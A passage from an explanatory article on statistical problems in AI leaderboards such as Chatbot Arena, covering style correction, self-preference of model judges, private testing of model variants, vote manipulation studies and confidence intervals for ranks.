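In both cases, leaving the advantage in the scores would reward popularity. If one company's models wrote half of all the earlier turns and another's wrote a twentieth, the first company would have the advantage ten times as often. The correction estimates how the models would rank without this advantage. Someone who plans to use one company's models for a whole conversation might still want to know how large the advantage is.

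### Length, formatting and speed

Chatbot Arena first corrected for writing style in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published by the group then running the site, added four columns to the regression, for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the column contains a normalized version of

(left answer's value − right answer's value) / (sum of the two values).

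Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) counts as small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but large between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each column a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent effect of lists came from making answers longer.

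The correction lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

These coefficients describe the voters and models of 2024 and don't apply to every kind of question. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

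The effects of style vary even more among model judges. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them on pairs that differed in a controlled way. Most favored formatted text over plain prose, and the bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was at most 0.04. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred longer answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). Applying a single length coefficient to these judges' pooled votes would therefore overcorrect some judges and push Claude's votes further toward shorter answers.

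Length alone did not explain the judges' choices. When one answer had been cut off, all five preferred the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

Response speed could also influence votes. If visitors watch the answers appear, they may favor the model that finishes first, or vote before the slower one is done. A column for the difference in response time could be added, as for length, but the two effects would be hard to separate because longer answers usually take longer to write. Hiding the answers until both are complete would remove much of the problem, and delaying some answers at random would make it possible to measure the effect of speed.

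### Is style a nuisance or part of the quality?

The argument for correcting for length and formatting is that a developer can make a model add headings and extra paragraphs without making its answers more accurate. If votes reward this, developers will raise their models' ranks by changing presentation, and buyers will learn less from the ranking about how accurate the models' answers are.

The argument against correcting is that presentation affects how useful an answer is. A table can make a comparison easier to read, and a longer explanation may contain the step the visitor was missing. The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. LMSYS acknowledges this with the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it spells out its reasoning.

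The difference can be large. Suppose A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's. Adjusting for length with the coefficient of 0.249 would then remove 43 points from A's 70-point lead, leaving 27. If half of the length effect came from useful content, A should have kept 49.

Measuring how much of the effect is padding requires an experiment that changes the style and holds the content fixed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes one by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4 percent of cases after the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6 percent after they changed the length. These rates are most informative when compared with the rate for a neutral rewrite, because a trivial edit may also reverse a judge's choice on a close pair. Rewriting an answer as a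 comprehensive list may also add content.

The uncorrected scores are better for predicting which answer visitors will pick. The corrected scores estimate which answer they would pick if the answers had the same length and formatting, which is more relevant to a company that will set its own format or pass the output to another program. Publishing both, as LMSYS did, also shows which models' ranks depend on style.

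### What counts as self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to pick its own answers more often than their quality justifies. Measuring it requires an estimate of how often an unbiased judge would have picked the same answers, because a judge that often picks its own answers may be writing better ones.

Suppose model A compares its own answers with B's and picks its own 70 percent of the time, and C, judging the same answers, picks A's 68 percent of the time. In the worked matrix, people preferred A 60 percent of the time.

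| Reference point | A's apparent self-preference |
|---|---|
| An even split (50%) | 20 points |
| People (60%) | 10 points |
| Another model as judge (68%) | 2 points |

The 20-point figure includes any real advantage in quality, and the 10-point figure includes tastes that language models share with each other but not with people. Only the comparison with C isolates something specific to A as a judge, and even those 2 points may reflect an unusual taste of A's that is unrelated to who wrote the text.

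Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on September 30, 2026, reports that model judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than people prefer those responses. This is a ratio, so the gap in percentage points depends on how often people choose the responses. If people chose a model's responses 30 percent of the time, the model would choose them 51 percent of the time. If people chose them 50 percent of the time, the model would choose them 85 percent of the time.

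*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also used human votes as the reference point, and found a stronger self-preference in GPT-4 than in the other models it tested. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) object that such comparisons wrongly assume that people and models distribute their ratings in the same way. For example, a model that rates everything generously would appear to favor itself.

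### A shared taste for model-written text

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, from October 2026, uses other models as the reference point and finds no clear self-preference. It reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues with product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. A person and five models had each described every item. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, with each pair shown in both orders.

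The results form a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. The analysis divides the share in each cell into four parts:

share = overall level + writer's effect + judge's effect + γ (only if writer and judge are the same model).

The writer's effect is how much judges overall favor a model's text, and the judge's effect is how much that judge favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, is what remains on the diagonal after removing both effects. In a complete square table, γ equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells.

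| Texts | Judge's own | Other models' | Premium (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | – | – | +1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

To test whether the premium could be due to chance, the analysis matched judges to writers in all 120 possible ways. The pooled premium was at least as large as the real one in 17 of them. A regression that treated the 21,828 choices as independent would have found a highly significant premium, but it would have greatly overstated the evidence, because the cells varied about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent.

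Arena's result is compatible with this one. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them only 36 percent of the time. Measured against people's choices, GPT-4 would seem to favor its own text by at least 41 percentage points, but the other models favored GPT-4's text about as much.

The reanalysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points. The results for films alone do not rule out a larger premium. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had to compare its own text directly with another model's, as judges do on a leaderboard. The author, Dmitrij Żatuchin, runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the result bears on its business.

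The same analysis gives a different result for an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. The premium in that experiment was 14.8 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 29.6. However, a passage written by a model repeats what that model would have answered without it, so the model may have favored its own answer over the retrieved text without preferring its own prose.

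### Twenty judges and pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 prompts and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders.

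The researchers counted a win for the judge's own answer only if the judge picked it in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated target in both orders when comparing two other models' answers.

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored those of other models, and three showed no significant difference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, at 31 points: it picked its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −23 points, with 19.3 percent compared with a baseline of 42.2 percent.

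The baseline accounts for position, because a judge that mostly follows position will rarely pick the same answer in both orders. It can't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The choice of target in each pair is arbitrary, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge makes consistent choices, and it is the same whether the judge likes or dislikes LongCat's style. If all judges preferred LongCat's answers to others with the same quality score, LongCat would show a large "self-preference" even if it didn't treat its own text differently.

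The missing comparison is how the other 19 models judged the same pairs. If they also picked LongCat's answers far more often than the alternatives, the 31 points would mostly reflect the general appeal of those answers. If they didn't, the case for self-preference would be much stronger.

The match in quality is also approximate. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer correlated at 0.658 and differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin that defines equal quality. On deliberately difficult cases, the labels of equal or unequal quality agreed with human judgments 79.8 percent of the time. This partly supports the method, but in many matched pairs one answer may still have been better.

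### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

An answer key gives a firmer measure of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming that have verifiable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The main measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

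A judge's preference for its own answer is *legitimate* if that answer is correct and *harmful* if the other answer is. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6 percent of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86 percent of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 95 of 100 pairs and always picks it, but also picks its own answer in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. It then picks its own answer 99 times, and 95 of those choices (96 percent) are legitimate, even though it fails to recognize 80 percent of its own errors.

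A strong judge's preference for itself on a leaderboard is therefore mostly deserved on such questions, at least against weaker rivals. The errors matter more when the rivals are equally strong, because the judge's own answer will then be the wrong one in about half of the pairs where only one answer is correct. Having the judge write longer reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

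Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, may have little to do with authorship. A model that has solved a problem incorrectly will probably approve of the same mistake in anyone's solution. To test this, a researcher could pair the correct answer with a wrong answer from a third model that made the same mistake. If the judge prefers that wrong answer as often as it prefers its own, it is repeating its error rather than favoring itself.

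### What a clean test needs

Three explanations for a real premium remain: the judge may recognize its own text, find its style familiar, or agree with its content. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* supports the first. In its fine-tuning experiments, models' self-preference grew in proportion to their ability to identify their own text. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reviews two studies of ten models that found no consistent self-recognition. It also reviews a third study, which found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

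A clean test of self-preference would have every model judge pairs of answers from all the models, including itself. Model A's preference for its own answer over B's could then be compared with C's and D's preferences on the same pair. This controls for the quality and general appeal of the text without requiring a quality score. An answer key or blinded human votes would still be useful, because the models could all share the same error.

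The questions should hide the models' names, since labeling a text as the judge's own can change its score even if the text stays the same. A separate set of questions with false labels would show how strong this effect is. Rewriting every answer in a common style would help separate familiarity from agreement with the content. Each pair should appear in both orders, with every choice recorded, so that the analysis can correct for differences in how often position decided the choice.

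The test also needs several models from each company, because with only one it can't separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for related models. Studies reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that judges favored models from their own family by 3 to 12 points, even when they never judged their own text. Excluding each judge's votes on its own answers would therefore not be enough to remove the bias from a ranking.

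Adding models improves the chance of detecting a premium more than adding choices does. A design like the one in the reanalysis, with five models, one set of texts and 200 choices per cell, would have a 66 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points. Increasing this to 3,000 choices per cell would raise the chance to 85 percent. Eight models with 200 choices per cell would do about as well, and ten would reach 92 percent.

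The size of the premium also matters less to a ranking than how it differs between judges. If every model judges all the pairs and favors itself by the same amount, all of them gain about equally and the order hardly changes. If only some models favor themselves, or if a single model that favors itself does all the judging, those models will rank too high. When a judge compares itself with an equally strong model, a premium of 2 percentage points would give it a lead of about 14 Elo points, and a premium of 10 would give it about 70.

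## Which models and votes enter the matrix

*Selection bias* is an error that comes from the choice of which models, prompts or votes to include. It can make a ranking misleading even when the judge is unbiased and each cell accurately records the comparisons it covers, because the comparisons as a whole favor some models over others.

### The best of k equal variants

Suppose that a developer trains k variants of a model, all equally good, tests each one privately and publishes only the highest score. The expected gain follows in four steps:

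1. Against equally strong opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of 347/√n Elo points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points.
2. Each variant's measured score is the same true score plus a random error of its own. The developer publishes the variant with the luckiest error.
3. The largest of k independent normal errors is on average e(k) standard errors above zero, where e(k) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The expected gain is therefore 347 e(k)/√n.
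4. Votes cast after publication played no part in the choice. Pooling m of them with the first n multiplies the gain by n/(n + m).

| Variants tested, 3,000 votes each | Expected gain | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 27,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The gain grows slowly with k, but even 10 points can move a model up several places where neighboring models are less than five points apart. The gain is much larger when there are few votes. If A's developer had tested ten copies of A against B, with 100 votes each, the best copy would have led B by about 125 points on average instead of 70. Discarding the test votes at release would remove the gain, but the score would have a wider confidence interval until enough new votes arrived.

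A developer can also improve its chance of ranking first by openly submitting copies of its model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) considers n developers who each have one equally good model. If one of them submits k copies, its chance of holding first place rises from 1/n to k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers and ten copies, the chance rises from 10 to 53 percent.

These calculations assume that the variants' errors are independent. This is nearly true on Arena even for identical copies, because each copy answers different prompts from different visitors. On a benchmark with fixed questions, identical copies would get the same score, so choosing the best would gain nothing. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies the cases in between. In its examples, 27 similar variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent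 ones, depending on how strongly the variants' scores correlate.

Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. The top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their accuracy on six benchmarks, had a lead of 2.61 standard errors. If the hidden variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56, this lead would still be significant after 17 tries but not after 20. Allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs reduces the limit to eight. Only 3 of 394 gaps between models ranked next to each other and from different providers were significant even without a correction for hidden variants.

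### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made private testing a public controversy with *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected 5,864 battles on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 such models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta tested its models just before releasing Llama 4. The attributions rely on the models' responses about their own origin, so some may be wrong, but Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

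Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models in Arena and began the inquiry after one of them seemed to appear unusually rarely. Arena depends on public trust in its ranking and on the companies that submit models.

Singh and colleagues made two charges about the rules, and both turn on fact:

- **The policy was undisclosed.** Arena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024. However, it also promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants. The testing of unreleased models was therefore public, but the permission to test many at once was apparently not spelled out.
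- **A few companies had preferential access.** Arena answered that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. Cohere's tests included variants submitted for the study itself. The data show that companies used private testing very unequally, which is compatible with equal permission if smaller developers had fewer models to test or didn't know that they could.

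Arena also defended publishing scores only for models that the public can use. Scores for unavailable models are of little use to visitors, but nobody can calculate how much of a published score is due to luck without knowing how many variants were discarded.

### Luck or a better variant

Estimates of the gain differ mostly because of modeling choices. An earlier version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a gain of about 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. The paper's current version simulates battles and fits Bradley–Terry scores, which gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary line still gives 100 points for 10 variants. Arena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

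Arena and Singh and colleagues hardly disagree about the expected gain from testing identical variants. For the same 50 tests and 3,000 votes, Arena gives 11 points and Singh and colleagues give 17.7. The second figure is too high because it uses √(2 ln k), which is always larger than e(k). The exact figure under their assumptions is 14.3. Ties could explain most of the remaining difference. If 35 percent of votes are ties and each counts as half a win, the scores vary less and the expected gain falls to 11.5.

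The larger figures come from variants whose true scores differ. Suppose, as Singh and colleagues also do, that those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the best measured score would be about 47 points above the average variant's true score. Only 4 of those points would be luck. The other 43 would remain after fresh votes because they reflect a better model.

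Arena argues that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and by this calculation most of the gain is not measurement error. But the "best" variant here is the one that is best at winning votes on Arena. A company with many tries can find the variant that suits Arena's visitors, while a rival with one submission has to guess, so the ranking partly measures how much each company tested.

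Users also don't benefit from the gain if they receive a different variant. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Simon Willison, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized for human preference. Arena then added the public version separately.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error. The overlap doesn't refute the charge, because best-of-k selection works by exploiting this kind of noise. Two different variants of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine models between them.

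### Who receives the votes

A company whose models appear more often in Arena receives more conversations, which it can use to improve its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download under some restrictions, had received a combined 29.7 percent, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 percent.

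Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9 percent, not 8.8 percent. The dispute is over which models count as open, since the two open categories in the paper's current version add up to 38.6 percent. Whether the division is fair depends on what the votes are for, so it can't be judged from either figure.

The companies' models also appeared at different rates. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34 percent of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka's. These maximums exaggerate the contrast, because each comes from a small daily sample of 100 to 200 battles, and a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high figure. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve visitors' experience.

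LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published a month after the dispute began, listed a sampling weight of 5 for new models until they reached 3,000 votes, 3 for the top ten models, and 1 for ordinary models. Companies that test many variants therefore collect more data as well as more chances of a lucky score. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent when it went from testing one variant to three.

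Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data to estimate how useful the data are. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
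| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a "112 percent" gain. Arena replied that a fixed test with a model judge differs from Arena and that the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues rely on the 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's ranking. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on this kind of prompt would gain as much in human votes. The experiment is good evidence that the data help on similar prompts, but we can infer little from it about how many places a model would rise on the leaderboard.

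Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. Past conversations are therefore useful preparation for future ones, although most prompts are new.

### Retired models and changing prompts

A leaderboard has to retire old models eventually, but a retired model's record gains no new votes. Between March 3 and April 23, 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in ten or fewer battles on average, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues call the unlisted cases silent deprecation. Silent and official deprecation together affected 88 to 89 percent of open models and 80 percent of proprietary ones. Arena didn't contest these figures in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

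Arena still includes battles against retired models when it computes scores, and since August 2025 it has also included them in the published vote counts. New models can't battle retired ones, so as the field changes, old and new models may be connected in the comparison graph only through a few models that stayed active long enough to battle both.

These connections become less reliable if the prompts change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. A model retired before such a change has no votes on the newer mix of prompts.

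Suppose that in the worked matrix the votes between A and B came from casual conversation, and the later votes between B and C came from programming. Suppose also that B would beat A by 60 to 40 on programming, just as it beats C. A and C would then be equally good at programming, but the fit puts A 141 points ahead of C because it adds A's lead over B in conversation to B's lead over C in programming. If B has retired, only direct votes between A and C, or votes through another shared opponent, can correct the error.

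Singh and colleagues simulated a similar case with four models and two kinds of task. One model lost to all the others on the first kind but beat two of them 80 to 90 percent of the time on the second. Retiring it before the second kind became common changed the whole order. In another simulation, removing many of the comparisons between seven models put four in the wrong place. Both simulations used invented win rates and graphs, so they show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not that Arena's graph had split or how wrong its scores were.

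### The current rules

Arena has since adopted some of the recommendations that Singh and colleagues made in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but not the two that would limit best-of-k selection most directly. Those were to publish the score of every variant tested and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Under Arena's current policy, providers may still test several variants, each under its own anonymous label, "subject to our system's constraints", and may withdraw them. Once a variant has at least 1,000 votes, Arena shares the result privately with the provider and removes the variant. With 1,000 votes each, the best of ten equally strong variants would gain about 17 points by chance and the best of fifty about 25, although Arena typically collects more votes.

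The main safeguard is the *preliminary* label, which Arena introduced on September 18, 2025. It applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, and it stays until the model has enough fresh votes. The May 2025 rule applied only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel, and it required 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but no longer specifies how many votes are enough, so readers can't tell how much of the original gain remains when the label disappears.

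Other rules are meant to ensure that the tested model matches the released one. A company that releases a model early on Arena can have the score listed if it publicly commits to a general release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the two models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Arena also requires at least 30 days of access after launch. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or prevent the score from appearing.

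Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 made these conditions stricter. The leaderboard now accepts only *first-party* models, meaning those offered by their own developer, and they must be accessible globally. In 2025, LMArena could list a version hosted by another company if it carried a label.

Arena can retire a model if it is no longer available, its series has a newer version, or several companies offer cheaper models with strictly better scores. Since June 2025 it has publicly listed every model it retires from battles. This addresses the complaint about silent removal, as long as the list also includes models Arena has nearly stopped showing. Arena has not adopted the proposal to retire the same proportion of open and proprietary models.

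A company could make its score more credible by doing more than these rules require. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for the number of candidates and a record showing that the company fixed the list before seeing any results. Scoring the chosen model on a separate set of votes, used only for that model, would remove the part of the score that came from luck, so no one would have to estimate it.

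### Careless and dishonest votes

Careless votes mostly shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Position bias has the same effect when it is equally common for every pair. Dishonest votes are more harmful because they all push the ranking in a chosen direction.

Published studies have measured how far such votes could move a model, using copies of old data and not the live site. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and tested three kinds of distortion:

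| What was distorted | Largest gain in rank |
|---|---|
| Votes | 20 places |
| Choice of prompts | 15 places |
| Set of models entered | 15 places |
| Prompts and models together | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. Even with prompts and models distorted together, only nine models rose by more than ten places. The experiments on votes and prompts also allowed additions of up to 10 percent of the dataset. Gains of two or three places required adding less than 2 percent, or 2,000 votes. Models just below a cluster of models with similar scores rose most easily, because a small change in score moved them past many others.

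Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of distorted votes needed to shift the rankings grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. On Arena's text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2 percent would be more than 100,000. Hundreds of votes can be enough to pass one nearly tied rival, but rising several places takes far more. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for search or code, are easier to distort.

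Honest decisions about which votes to keep can also change the ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would do most to change the leader. In a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing fewer than four votes in every 100,000 put a different model first. When a random 1 percent of votes was removed instead, the leader stayed the same in 77 percent of trials. The leader was therefore almost tied with its closest rival, and a filter that affected the two differently could decide first place.

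By 2025 Arena already used bot protection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before publication so that staff could check for problems. In September 2025 it added the filter for anomalous voting patterns, which is meant to exclude arbitrary choices. Other changes followed:

- **October 2025:** Arena removed the rare battles in which a model had met itself through two different connections.
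- **January 2026:** The new pipeline extended the removal of duplicate votes to the image and video leaderboards. Arena warned that scores based on few votes could change more than others.
- **March 2026:** It limited votes on videos to the person who had written the prompt. Other members of its Discord community had previously been able to vote too.

The filter for anomalous users should work best against random clicking. It may miss people who vote dishonestly on only a few pairs, and it may exclude people whose tastes are sincere but unusual. Arena did not report what share of votes the filter removes. Publishing the ranking with and without those votes would show whether the filter changes the order, and which models gain from it.

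Fleisig and colleagues also tested a defense that limits the effect of adding weak models to the list by giving less weight to wins by models that perform poorly overall. The largest gain from added models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. For skewed prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally. That would prevent a large number of similar prompts from deciding the order, but someone would have to define the groups and justify counting a rare kind of question as much as a common one.

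## How certain a rank is

A leaderboard with honest votes and a fair choice of models is still based on a sample. Other visitors, or the same visitors on another day, would have voted a little differently, and the order might have changed. Confidence intervals estimate the size of this random variation, but they don't show bias.

### Scores, differences and ranks

A score, the difference between two scores, and a rank can be uncertain to very different degrees. In the worked matrix, the scale is set so that the four models average 1,000, and A scores 1,148 with a standard error of 32 points. If the researcher instead fixes D's score and measures the other models from there, A's standard error rises to 55, although the votes are the same. The difference between A's and B's scores has a standard error of 35 on either scale.

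*CoArena* (2026), which proposes a public arena for AI agents, describes score intervals that are thousands of Elo points wide when only a weak pull toward zero fixes the scores' overall level. The intervals narrow once the researcher removes the uncertainty that all the scores share.

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their score intervals overlap. The 95 percent intervals for A (1,085 to 1,212) and B (1,038 to 1,118) overlap, but the interval for A's lead over B runs from 1 to 140 points, which just excludes zero.

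The certainty of a model's rank depends on how close the other models' scores are. D's interval is 101 points wide and B's is 81, but D's rank is more certain because no other model has a score close to D's. B's interval overlaps those of A and C.

### Bootstrap and closed-form intervals

The *bootstrap* imitates the collection of new votes by reusing the old ones:

1. Draw a new set of votes of the same size at random from the recorded votes, returning each vote after drawing it. Some votes then appear several times and others not at all.
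2. Fit scores to the new set.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Take the middle 95 percent of a model's scores as its interval. The middle 95 percent of the differences between two models gives the interval for their difference.

A *closed-form* interval needs only one fit. It uses the curvature of the likelihood at its maximum. If a small change in a score makes the recorded votes much less probable, the votes determine that score precisely. For two models, this gives a variance of 1 / (n p(1 − p)). For more models, the software puts the same quantities into a matrix and inverts it to get the variances of all scores and differences. The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example that LMArena published with its Arena-Rank package, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85, so its standard error is 3.29 and its interval runs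 from 1,117.61 to 1,130.53. Part of the package's gain in speed comes from using closed-form intervals instead of the bootstrap.

With many votes on every model, the two methods should nearly agree. The bootstrap is unreliable for models that almost never lose. If a model lost one of its 100 comparisons, about 37 percent of the resampled sets would omit that loss, leaving the model with no finite score. The closed-form interval is also unreliable for such models, because it assumes that errors are roughly normal. *CoArena* avoids the problem by withholding a new agent's fitted score until the agent has 30 battles.

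### Votes that come in groups

In their basic form, both methods treat every vote as independent. But votes by the same person reflect the same tastes, and votes on the same prompt are all affected by its peculiarities. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real chat logs, notes that users often resubmit nearly identical prompts. Grouping these conversations in the analysis changed the study's intervals but not its estimates.

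The correction for judges with correlated errors also applies to votes. If they come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) ρ.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 answers to the same 350 prompts. The correlation between answers to a given prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 answers per prompt, it inflated the variance by a factor of 5.15. The answers were therefore worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the original confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

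Bakshi and colleagues found a factor of 1.71 in the 2024 Arena votes. With the same factor in the worked matrix, the interval for A's lead over B would be −20 to 161 points instead of 1 to 140, so the lead would no longer be significant.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this by adding up the errors within each group before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction count in full. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale from counting each answer separately, when answers within a group are unrelated, to counting the whole group as one observation, when they always agree. A bootstrap can achieve the same by drawing whole users or prompts. *CoArena* groups votes by judge and publishes no interval unless there are more judges than scores to estimate. Its example with five agents and 211 votes would have had no intervals if only three people had cast all the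 votes.

The right way to group answers depends on what the reader wants to generalize to. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models by accuracy on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. Grouping by wording changed little. The narrow intervals apply only to those exact questions, while the wider ones estimate the ranking on new subjects. Readers of a vote-based leaderboard likewise have to choose whether to generalize to more votes from the same visitors, to new visitors, or to new kinds of prompt.

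### Ninety-five percent for each model or for the whole order

If ten models each have a 95 percent interval for their score and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten intervals contain the true scores is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. For 50 models, it is about 8 percent. These figures are approximate because fitted scores share some of their errors, but a table of 95 percent intervals doesn't give 95 percent confidence that every interval contains its true score. A ranking of ten models also implies 45 pairwise comparisons, each of which could be wrong.

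*Simultaneous* intervals are wide enough that, 95 percent of the time, all of them contain their true values. Sargent and colleagues estimate how large the largest error among the pairwise differences is likely to be, then widen every interval to match. For ten models with equally precise, independent scores, each difference needs a margin of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, and for 50 models it needs about 4.

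These intervals give each model a range of possible ranks. If three models are certainly better than model M, M's best possible rank is fourth. If two are certainly worse, its worst possible rank is third from last. A model certainly belongs in the top five if its worst possible rank is fifth or better. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) constructs a range for a single model's rank and wider, simultaneous ranges for all models' ranks. The single range is enough for a developer who cares about one model chosen in advance, but a reader who looks through the whole leaderboard for surprises needs the simultaneous ones.

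### Arena's rank spread

In November 2025, Arena began to publish two figures for each model. The *raw rank* is its place when the models are sorted by score, without ties. The *rank spread* gives the best and worst rank the model could have, based on all the confidence intervals:

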